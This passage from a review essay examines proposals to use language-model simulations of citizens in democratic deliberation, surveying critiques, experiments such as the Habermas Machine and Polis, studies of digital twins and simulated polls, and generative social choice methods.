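2. For that to work, the losing side needs a reason to accept the result.
3. People have such a reason when the procedure is fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote meets these conditions if a constitution protects basic rights and permanent minorities.
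4. A decision by a language model does not meet them. Nobody can inspect how the model gets from people's opinions to a result, a repeat run might give a different result, and nobody can rule out bias in the model or tampering by outsiders.

They conclude that language models should not replace these procedures. Leike's design partly answers the complaint about transparency. A developer could publish the discussion, count the votes by an explicit rule and fix the random settings so that others could repeat the run. But nobody could explain why a copy with a given background voted as it did. A losing voter could check the count but would have to trust the ballots. Voters in an ordinary election don't know each other's reasons either, but they know that real people cast the votes.

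Lazar and Manuali's second argument would hold even if the copies predicted everyone's vote perfectly. They see political participation as valuable in itself, and nobody develops civic virtue by leaving politics to an AI agent. They also value the experience of meeting opponents, seeing the question from their side and changing one's mind. A simulated copy of a voter might come to understand the other side, but the voter would not. Real political conflict also uncovers information that would otherwise stay hidden, and gives leaders a chance to propose something nobody already wanted.

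The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* adds that deliberative schemes tend to overlook organised factions competing for power. It argues that stable democracies depend on lasting relationships among people, which temporary mini-publics do not provide. That criticism applies to real mini-publics as well as simulated ones.

### Agreement that settles nothing

Connor (2026) argues in *Computing consensus* that the consensus computers find is often an illusion. The paper criticizes Polis, an online platform used by governments and civic groups. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's, but cannot reply. The software groups people who voted alike and picks out the statements with the most support. According to Connor, people who deliberate build a consensus by talking through concrete concerns, whereas the developers of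 Polis treat it as a pattern already present in the votes. A language model can then put that pattern into words so general that almost anyone would accept them, and the group may think it agrees even though the agreement commits nobody to doing anything.

Connor's main example comes from Bowling Green, Kentucky, where residents used Polis in 2018 to discuss how to improve the area. Small and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, gave data from this exercise to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and asked it to write statements likely to win broad agreement. One was "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". The residents' own most popular statements were complaints about cable prices and traffic on a particular road. They also voted 509 to 23 that officials connected to a project should abstain from voting on it. The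 residents mostly made demands of local government, while Claude's statements mostly described what "we" should do.

This evidence is limited. Claude wrote only six statements, the prompt asked for consensus, and the summary it worked from already lacked street and company names. Nobody asked the residents whether they agreed with the result. The residents' votes also count against part of Connor's argument, because they show that people can agree almost unanimously on specific demands before discussing them. The problem here arose when a language model rewrote those demands.

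Simulated groups can produce empty agreement too. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which language models represented simulated people and drafted rules for governing swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the models already agreed. The simulated people were easily satisfied with general policy statements. The researchers then had the models divide a fixed budget among four priorities, which produced more varied results and left more room for dissatisfaction. A developer could similarly ask a simulated mini-public to choose between drafts of a joke instead of agreeing on principles for humour.

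### A chatbot's default and a city's traffic rule

Leike answers such criticism by comparing the simulation with what would happen without it. He argues that it is a cheap approximation whose results people can dispute, and that the alternative is for a company to decide alone. How convincing these replies are depends on the decision.

The first case is whether a chatbot should tell the stinginess joke by default. Without a simulation, a few employees would write the rule, so the simulation would not replace an election or a citizens' assembly. Users who dislike the result could read the discussion and dispute it, and the company could reverse its decision the next day. Nobody has to obey a chatbot's default, so the losing side needs less of a reason to accept it. Lazar and Manuali largely agree. They think equality and authorisation matter much less for a chatbot's conversational norms than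 for the use of state power, and they see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots.

Some defaults matter more than a joke, though. Leike's examples include what a chatbot should say to someone who asks about abortion, and one answer to that question could reach a great many people. Comparing the simulation with a company's own choice can also make the simulation look better than it is. A company that picks the questions, the background texts and the voting rule, and can ignore the result, is still making the decision itself. It can use the simulation to avoid responsibility, just as it could use a modelled jury. Leike would let outsiders change the settings and see how the result changes, which would make this harder. It would be harder still if the company had to explain publicly each time it overruled the result.

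Now suppose a city council wants to ban cars from the main shopping street and fine drivers who ignore the ban. It simulates a mini-public of 100 residents, which approves the ban 60 to 40, and the council treats the result as binding. A shopkeeper who expects to lose customers asks why the result should count. The council can produce a transcript in which a simulated shopkeeper made the same objection, but the real one never got to speak or vote. All of Lazar and Manuali's premises apply here, since the rule is compulsory and the residents' interests directly conflict.

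Leike's replies are much weaker in this case. The city has only one question to settle, so it could convene a real mini-public. The alternative is a vote by an elected council, which already has the authority to decide. Letting residents appeal would help only if real people heard the appeals, and those people could have made the decision themselves. Leike does not defend this use. He wants people involved in every important decision and warns against relying too heavily on simulated democracy.

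The council might instead use the simulation to look for likely objections before consulting residents. Even then, *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy (2026)* warns that officials often lack the technical knowledge to question a simulation, so it can replace their judgment instead of informing it. The paper proposes giving the people affected a real say in how the simulation is designed, tested and interpreted. *Cognitive Digital Twins (2026)* argues that the danger is greater when an institution prefers simulation because real participation would be slower, more expensive or more likely to meet resistance.

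Leike and his critics therefore disagree mainly about the many decisions between the two extremes, and about who should sort them. Small and colleagues are stricter. They accept using predicted votes to amplify what participants have said, but reject replacing participants with simulations, for both ethical and performance reasons.

### Systems built since the proposal

Some later systems give the people they represent a continuing role. Habermolt, a public website that Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *Habermolt*, gives each user an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then join discussions while the user is away, write an opinion and rank the statements other agents propose. The user can edit or withdraw anything the agent contributed, and the site recalculates the result. Each week, an email asks the user to check an action that may have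 misrepresented them. Low and colleagues criticise pure simulation for giving the people it imitates no way to see or correct what it does.

Their data show why such corrections matter. When agents wrote opinions from their notes alone, the opinions in a discussion had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means the same content. The average was 0.649 when the agents first interviewed users on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the difference suggests that an agent with little information about its user's views tends to give the language model's own view.

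Equal representation also doesn't guarantee equal influence. In another experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions about dividing a budget and scored how similar each simulated person's preferred budget was to the group's final one. The score was 100 minus half the sum of the differences, so someone who wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 would score 80 if the group chose 25 for each priority. People got results closer to their preferences when they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferred numbers. Speaking later also helped, as did having an agent based on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the other four models. A mini-public with perfectly balanced membership could therefore still favour people who know how to instruct an agent.

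The same researchers asked 746 people to try the process. On average, participants rated it as fairer than having a single AI system interview them and write the policy alone. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly when participants spoke for themselves in a discussion with AI agents, although most preferred this. These ratings suggest that people may accept having an agent speak for them, but nobody in the study was bound by the resulting policy. The experiment therefore doesn't answer Lazar and Manuali's question about why losers should accept a binding decision. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

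*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, does not require the simulated participants to agree. The system is for policymakers, who start by describing a policy problem. A language model then proposes a cast of people the policy would affect, each with a demographic background and a set of values. Users can also choose the cast themselves. The choice matters because later steps cannot recover a point of view missing from the cast.

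The simulated people then debate under formal rules. Each proposal must include a supporting argument, and each objection must quote the argument it attacks. Unanswered objections stand. The system records the exchanges as a graph showing which arguments contradict each other, and counts a proposal as agreed only if the participants have resolved the contradictions. Otherwise, the disagreement becomes part of the result. A final report assesses the competing proposals by several standards, such as different ethical traditions or the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. For the car ban, the report might show that shopkeepers and parents still disagree because the shopkeepers put income first and the parents put safety first. The council would then have to choose openly between them.

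This avoids some of the false consensus that Connor describes, but the disagreement may be artificial too. Because the cast has to include the main conflicting points of view, an unresolved debate shows that some arguments conflict, but not how many residents hold each view. The participants may also be less varied than they look. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) found that groups of language models start with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies, and that giving them personas did not make them deliberate as people do.

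KITA AI can also rerun past policy debates using only web sources from before the decision. Because a model may have learned the outcome in training, the system can change the details of the case and check whether its proposals change. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe these tests but report no results. They warn that the output carries the biases of the underlying models, that experts should interpret it, and that nobody should treat it as a consultation with the population.

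## Simulated groups compared with real ones

Leike prefers to check a simulated mini-public by whether it reaches the decision a real one would. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) reports a check of this kind on 100 small groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle online. For each group, Shao set up a group of language-model agents, one for each member, and started each agent from the answer that member gave before the discussion.

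### Four cards and a rule

The puzzle is the Wason card selection task. There are four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose they show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The players say which cards they would turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Many people choose the 4, but nothing on its other side could break the rule.

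The discussions came from DeliData, a public collection of 500 text chats with about four people in each. Shao used 400 of them to choose settings for the simulation and kept 100 for the test. Each agent saw the cards, the rule and its own starting answer, but not the solution or anything the real group had written. In the main version, Shao also told each agent to defend its starting answer and reminded it at every turn. Without a starting answer to defend, the agents would have solved the puzzle, which language models do far more often than people. In the main test, the agents ran on one DeepSeek model, either in a chat mode or in a reasoning mode that works through a problem before answering. Shao repeated the test with a second model, Qwen3-14B.

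### Members who never post

Shao counted a group as reaching full consensus if every member ended with the same cards. Even for the real groups, the consensus rate depends on how the researcher treats silent members, and about a fifth of the participants never posted a message. Suppose three people agree on A and 7, while a fourth, who first chose A and 4, writes nothing. DeliData keeps the fourth person's first answer, so the group counts as divided. That person may have read every message and agreed, or may have left the discussion.

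| Scoring rule for the human groups | Groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| All members, with old answers carried forward | 100 | 24.0% |
| Only answers that members actually submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted a message | 100 | 57.0% |
| Only groups in which everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |

The agents had to give a final answer, and only 0.2% of them stayed silent. They reached full consensus in 86% of groups in chat mode, 96% in reasoning mode and 66% with Qwen3-14B. Comparing those rates with the human rate of 24% would be misleading, because part of the difference comes from how the human answers were recorded. In the 45 groups where everyone had posted, the agents agreed more often than the people by 34.1 percentage points in chat mode and 44.4 in reasoning mode. When only submitted answers were counted, the gaps were 34.0 and 43.9 points.

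Shao chose these two comparisons after seeing the results, and with 45 groups the margin of error is wide (19 to 49 points for chat mode). But the comparison planned in advance found a difference in the same direction, and the gap is too large for the scoring rule to explain. The absence of silent members is also a fault in itself, because when everybody speaks, each opinion is challenged more than it would be in a real group.

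### Unanimous and wrong

The agents' agreement was a poor guide to whether they were right. To test how much they relied on already knowing the famous puzzle, Shao replaced its letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle" but kept the logic the same.

| Groups | All right | All wrong, same answer | No full consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (old answers carried forward) | 11% | 13% | 76% |
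| Agents, chat mode | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Agents, reasoning mode | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Agents, chat mode, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| Agents, reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% | 1% |

With the new wording, groups in reasoning mode agreed even more often, but three-quarters of them agreed on a wrong answer.

Shao also reran the original puzzle with the other agents' messages hidden. Consensus in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of the agreement in that mode came from the exchange, including nearly all the agreement on wrong answers. In reasoning mode, consensus fell only from 100% to 91%, because the agents mostly reached the same solution on their own. A group of agents can therefore agree too much either because its members give in to each other or because they were too similar from the start.

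### From a puzzle to opinions

Because the puzzle has a right answer, researchers can tell whether a group agreed on the right one. But this also makes it weak evidence about disputes over values, which have no correct solution for people to converge on. Shao tested one such question by comparing agents with 20 students, in five groups, who had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents changed their starting opinions less than the students did, the opposite of their error on the puzzle, but five groups are too few to establish a pattern.

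*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test. In it, 2,788 people in groups of four discussed statements such as "Euthanasia can be justified". Each person privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, chatted with the other three members one at a time, and then gave a second rating. The researchers repeated the discussions with agents, each given one person's demographics, first rating and reasons. The standard deviation of the private ratings within a group fell on average by 0.10 among the people and by 0.34 among agents run on Llama 3.1 8B. Many people began and ended with an extreme view, while the agents tended to move toward the middle of the scale. Some moved past the middle. For example, one person distrusted the news media throughout, but the agent simulating that person wrote that its view had changed and finished at the other end of the scale.

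Real groups whose members lean the same way often become more extreme as they talk, as Sunstein described. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) looked for this polarisation in simulated groups and found none in its baseline runs. The groups whose members started furthest apart agreed on a position 0.58 scale points closer to the centre than their initial ratings. A developer who used such a simulation to check whether a discussion might inflame a dispute could be falsely reassured.

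### A nuclear poll, rerun with agents

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* reran it with 498 agents built from real respondents' records of age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then debated in groups of six. The researchers repeated the simulation with six language models. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

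| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Range over all six models | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% |

The real panel favoured resuming construction, but all the simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. Two of the models came close to the real figure after the information stage, but their figures had fallen to that level while the panel's had risen, and they moved away from it again during the debate. The real panel's overall opinion changed little during its three days of discussion, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than any of the models.

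In a control condition, each agent went through the same three rounds but saw only its own earlier messages. The final shares were within 9 points of those from the debates, and in four of the six models they were closer to the real panel's than the debate results were. On other policy questions, the researchers had also found that 35% to 50% of agents changed sides during a debate, but that groups reached nearly the same final split when agents couldn't see each other's messages. Two language models that graded the transcripts rated the monologues at least as highly as the debates for reasoning and respect.

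In another test, each agent read an argument against its position, and only the label identifying the argument's source varied. Fewer agents switched sides when the label named another participant than when there was no label. When the label presented the argument as the agent's own previous statement, 81% to 93% switched.

This may be compatible with Chuang and colleagues' finding that agents move too far towards their partners, although the two seem to conflict. If every agent drifts towards its language model's default view, an agent that starts at one end of the scale will usually move towards its partner even if the partner has no influence. Only a run without partners can separate drift from persuasion, so anyone who simulates a mini-public should include one.

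When asked directly, all six models correctly reported that the panel had recommended resuming construction, so lack of knowledge does not explain their failure. But the agents had less help than participants in the real event, which included expert presentations, question sessions and moderators. Each agent also had only five facts about the person it played, and the models ran with reasoning turned off. The result is strong evidence against simple simulations of this type and weaker evidence against Leike's design, which uses a page or two about each person and a model trained on real deliberations.

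### Copies built from interviews and surveys

AI models simulate a person more accurately when they are given a fuller description of that person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also took surveys, played economic games for real money and answered the same questions again two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received different amounts of this material and predicted the participants' answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the material.

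| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always give the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Paragraph that the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide such scores by how consistently people repeat their own answers. On that scale, the interview-based copies score 87%, compared with 75% for a program that always gives the most common answer.

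These results suggest that Leike's page or two of background could work if it contains the right information. A short paragraph of self-description did no better than demographics. But when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. Rich descriptions did not help with the economic games, where no set of prompted copies predicted people's choices better than the average choice did. The copies acted too much like players trying to maximise their earnings.

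*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported much weaker results. In this literature, a digital twin is a language model given a great deal of data about one real person. Each twin in this study had one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to applying for jobs. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's own was 0.20, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences among people. The twins' answers were barely more accurate than answers based on demographics alone (0.748 against 0.746, where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629).

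The choice of model may explain part of the contrast, since most of Peng and colleagues' results come from the older GPT-4.1, though newer models did no better in their tests. The difference in questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues mostly asked the copies to predict social attitudes, which are easier to infer from someone's views on religion and family. Those views are a poorer guide to how the person will react to an unfamiliar situation, and questions about chatbot behaviour are often unfamiliar. The twins also had a consistent slant on technology. They were more accepting of hiring algorithms and less bothered by targeted advertising than the people they copied. A company that asked such twins what its chatbot should be allowed to do might hear too few objections.

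### The right average with nobody objecting

A simulation can get a group's average wrong, or get the average right but lose the differences between members. Suppose twelve people rate how offensive a joke is, from 1 to 7, and a rating of 5 or more means the person objects to it.

| Group | Ratings | Average | Members who object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | Nine 1s, three 5s | 2 | 3 |
| Simulation A | Nine 2s, three 6s | 3 | 3 |
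| Simulation B | Twelve 2s | 2 | 0 |

Simulation B would be better for a pollster who wanted only the average, but it is much worse for a jury or a discussion. Nobody in it would explain why the joke is demeaning, so the other members could not learn from that objection or look for a compromise. There would also be no strong feelings to count under rules that give weight to them, such as quadratic voting. Simulation A has the wrong average but keeps the three objectors, and a small survey of real people would reveal that its ratings are a point too high. Subtracting a number from Simulation B's ratings, or adding a thousand more copies, would not supply the missing objectors.

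Both errors occur in actual simulations. The average for Peng and colleagues' twins differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, so thousands of twins estimate that average about as accurately as ten randomly chosen people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In the Korean study, personas chose their top two of eight or nine options on each of three environmental questions. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people matched the same way.

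Copies can also be too consistent in their politics. The average correlation between a person's ideology and their other attitudes was 0.26 among Park and colleagues' participants, 0.57 among copies built from demographics, and 0.38 among copies built from interviews and surveys. Real conservatives and liberals often hold a few opinions that don't fit the label, and those opinions can make compromise possible.

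In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked models to answer as people described only by a label, such as "Black woman" or "person with impaired vision". They also collected written answers from 3,200 people, some answering as themselves and others as they imagined a member of another group would. For several groups, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own words. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the faces of people at the border. The researchers suggest that this happens because text that names a group often comes from people outside it.

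Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group and measure. They tested models from 2023, but the Korean study found the same lack of variety in models from 2026. The imitation effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, because the label made little difference to those answers.

These errors matter most when a developer trains a model on simulated votes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a method that gives a language model citizen profiles based on census data, has each simulated citizen choose between two outcomes, and uses the share of votes as the training target. If a quarter of real citizens would vote against an outcome but every simulated citizen votes for it, the model is trained to reflect 100% support instead of 75%.

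### Ways to restore the missing variety

Richer descriptions recover some of the variety. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of the copies' answers was 70% of the human figure with demographics alone and 87% with interviews and surveys. But each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. The method also requires real people to interview, so it can't be used for the invented participants that Leike's design allows.

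Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, blame much of the sameness on the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Before that training, a model has learned to continue text by a great many authors. Its chance of producing the reply u in the context c is roughly

p(u | c) = Σ p(z | c) · p(u | c, z)

where z stands for a possible speaker, with that speaker's moods and beliefs. The model in effect picks someone who might be talking and then what that person would say. Assistant training replaces this mixture with a single helpful voice, and a persona prompt only dresses it up. In tests on five collections of conversations, models without assistant training predicted people's next messages better than the same models with it.

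These base models also produce replies that go off topic or no longer fit what the speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore pair a base model with an assistant model. The base model writes several candidate replies, and the assistant picks one without editing it. This pairing gave the best overall combination of accuracy and diversity. However, the tests measured whether the messages resembled human ones, and a realistic message can still express an opinion that the person being simulated doesn't hold.

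Another approach is to correct the simulation with data from real people. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, generate a large and deliberately varied set of agents and have them answer questions from a real survey. A regression then drops most of the agents and weights the rest so that their combined answers match the published results. Across 14 US surveys, the mean squared error on questions the regression had not used was 0.014, or roughly a 12-point miss on the share choosing an answer. Each survey cost about 80 cents.

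Weighting can't change the result when all the agents give the same answer, as with the twelve 2s in Simulation B, so the method depends on variety in the original set. The weights also match the population as a whole and don't link an agent to any particular kind of person, so an agent with a large weight may help predict totals without being a credible speaker for anyone in a debate.

Survey data can also help a model learn how groups differ. On the Korean study's eight policy questions, personas without such data identified which of two groups was more favourable in only 49 of 110 comparisons. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports 84.3% on European surveys for a model trained on survey results, and between 80% and 83% for two Claude models given a few examples in the prompt. A statistical model based on demographics reached 76.8%, so a language model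 isn't needed for much of this success.

All these corrections apply to opinions before a discussion. To make the discussion itself more realistic, Chuang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on part of their human conversations and tested it on groups it had not seen. With training, the standard deviation of private ratings fell by 0.06 instead of 0.34, close to the fall of 0.10 among humans. The improvement carried over to new topics and to two other small models, but the trained agents still made errors about which individuals would change their minds. These results modestly support the step in Leike's proposal that trains the model on recorded deliberations, although the conversations were four-minute chats between two people.

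## Experiments in which people took part

A wrong prediction of someone's vote does less damage if that person can see the result and reject it. Several research teams have built systems in which a language model drafts statements on a question, a model predicts how each participant would judge them, and people then judge the chosen statements themselves. The moderators' juries in the jury learning study had no such check.

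### Drafting a statement for a divided group

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in 746 groups of four or five. Each member wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, used the opinions to draft 16 consensus statements. A reward model then used each participant's own opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. The system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement, and the participants rated it.

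Groups preferred these statements to those of a Chinchilla model that was only prompted more than 70% of the time. Most of that advantage came from training the model to write better statements. Using predicted votes to choose among drafts added a smaller but statistically significant improvement, which the researchers measured by comparing the chosen draft with a single unselected draft from the same trained model. Participants also preferred their favourite machine statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time, but those members had not been trying to write something everyone could accept.

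To test whether the statements were just well-written platitudes that might please any group, Bakker and colleagues sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected the particular opinions that went into them.

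The choice of aggregation rule made no measurable difference. The researchers compared the average, a rule that protects the least satisfied member, and one in between. They point out that choosing by the average had already raised the least satisfied member's rating. All 16 drafts aim at consensus, so different rules may rank them similarly.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this into the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. The machine turns the predicted scores into rankings and uses them as votes to choose among the 16 drafts.

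Suppose three people discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the model has drafted only three statements. One would lower it for all elections, one would keep it at 18, and one would try 16 in local elections first. From the written opinions, the reward model predicts these rankings:

| Participant | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | All elections | Local trial | Keep 18 |
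| Ben | Keep 18 | Local trial | All elections |
| Carla | Local trial | All elections | Keep 18 |

Each statement has one first-choice vote, so a count of first choices ends in a tie. The local trial wins the election because Ben and Carla prefer it to the full change, and Ana and Carla prefer it to keeping the age at 18.

The machine uses the Schulze method, which picks the option that beats all the others head to head, if there is one. If three options form a cycle, it ignores the narrowest of the three majorities. Near-copies can't change which idea wins, provided every voter ranks them next to each other. In the earlier example of 100 raters and a worse copy of answer B, the Schulze method picks A with or without the copy.

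If the reward model wrongly predicts that Carla would rather lower the age for all elections, that statement beats both of the others by two votes to one, and the machine proposes the option Ben likes least. The participants have a chance to reject a badly chosen statement, because the machine runs the whole procedure several times and they rank the resulting statements themselves. They then criticise the winner in private, the machine drafts revisions that take the criticisms into account, and the participants rank again. However, they never see the drafts that the predicted votes eliminated.

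### A modest win over human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 people, including those who supplied training data. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

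The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but participants still agreed with them more strongly than with the mediators' after a correction for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view. The mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional. However, the machine writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

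In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. People may favour a text simply because they worked on it, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked those statements higher, which suggests that the criticisms themselves improved the text.

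### Opinions before and after

Participants also gave their own position on each question before and after the session. The study measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person in a group of five moving to the larger side adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such move for every five discussions.

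Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change, so reading other views was not enough. The effect may come from mediation in general rather than AI mediation in particular, because opinions converged about as much in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The comparison also left out ordinary conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups allocated money to charities, and their consensus score rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator and by 26.4 points under one of the AI facilitation strategies.

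The machine gave minority opinions at least their proportional share of the text. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Tessler and colleagues estimated from text embeddings that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But the majority gained supporters more often than the minority did, growing in 29% to 32% of discussions while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

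### A citizens' assembly of 200

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test the machine on a more representative group, the researchers asked the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, to select 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. These participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. They endorsed the statements about as strongly as earlier participants had, and agreement within groups rose by a similar amount.

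Since every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
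| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinions on Brexit did not change. The evidence of a change is strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three topics. All the groups used the machine, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of thinking about a question for 15 minutes. The researchers checked whether groups shifted more when the statements leaned towards a position, and found no significant link. The assembly also heard no experts and had no fact-finding stage. Because the machine does not check facts either, a group that shares a misconception may receive a polished statement of it.

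### Agreement as a goal

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design puts too much value on agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be structured towards consensus. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, doubts that a process in which people never meet counts as deliberation. He thinks much of deliberation's value lies in participants coming to trust or respect each other, which the study didn't measure.

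Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation may lose the relationships people build in person. On agreement, they reply that a statement can set out several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where the group stands. That possibility makes the endorsement ratings harder to interpret, because someone who endorses a fair summary hasn't necessarily moved towards anyone else's position. But in two-thirds of discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did, which suggests that some people's views did move.

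Participants may also have trusted the machine for poor reasons. In a response summarised in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that people may see such a system as objective because they misunderstand the choices behind it, such as the ranking method. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), however, describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, though they did not judge any AI statements. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups made decisions with a human facilitator, a language model facilitator or neither. Participants found the model more distracting than the human, but tended to prefer whichever arrangement they had experienced.

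Groups of five also make the machine's task easier. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up to the Habermas Machine study, warns that seeking endorsement from a very large group could produce short, bland statements. It suggests working in layers, so that a thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among groups of tables, and participants could inspect the statement at every level. But they would still have to read, write and return as the discussion continued. Low and colleagues argue that human attention is now the main limit on such systems.

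### A slate that represents each large group

One way to avoid blandness is to produce several statements instead of one. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) proposed a method for this in *Generative Social Choice*. Each statement in the slate represents an equal share of the participants, and the statements may contradict each other. The paper proves that the slate gives every large enough group some representation.

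Suppose *n* people share a slate of *k* statements, and u_i(α) measures how well statement α captures person i's view. The slate satisfies balanced justified representation if we can assign about n/k people to each statement, with ω(i) as person i's statement, so that there is no group S, statement α and rating level θ for which

|S| ≥ n/k, and u_i(α) ≥ θ > u_i(ω(i)) for every i in S

If a group is large enough to deserve a statement and all its members rate some statement α at or above a certain level, at least one of them must be assigned a statement they rate at that level or higher. α can be any statement the group might have wanted, including one nobody has written.

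In a hypothetical group of ten people, six want a chatbot to tell jokes that mock a nationality, two want it to refuse, and two want it to check with the user first. A slate of five statements represents the group, so each statement stands for two people. A slate with four statements in favour of the jokes and one for refusal fails the test, because the two people who want the chatbot to check first are enough to warrant a statement, and both would prefer a statement for checking to any on the slate. A slate with three statements in favour, one for refusal and one for checking passes. If only one person wanted the chatbot to check first, the slate could leave that view out.

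The procedure builds the slate one statement at a time. With 100 people and five statements, a language model first looks for the statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. The 20 people with the highest predicted ratings then count as represented and drop out, and the search repeats among the remaining 80.

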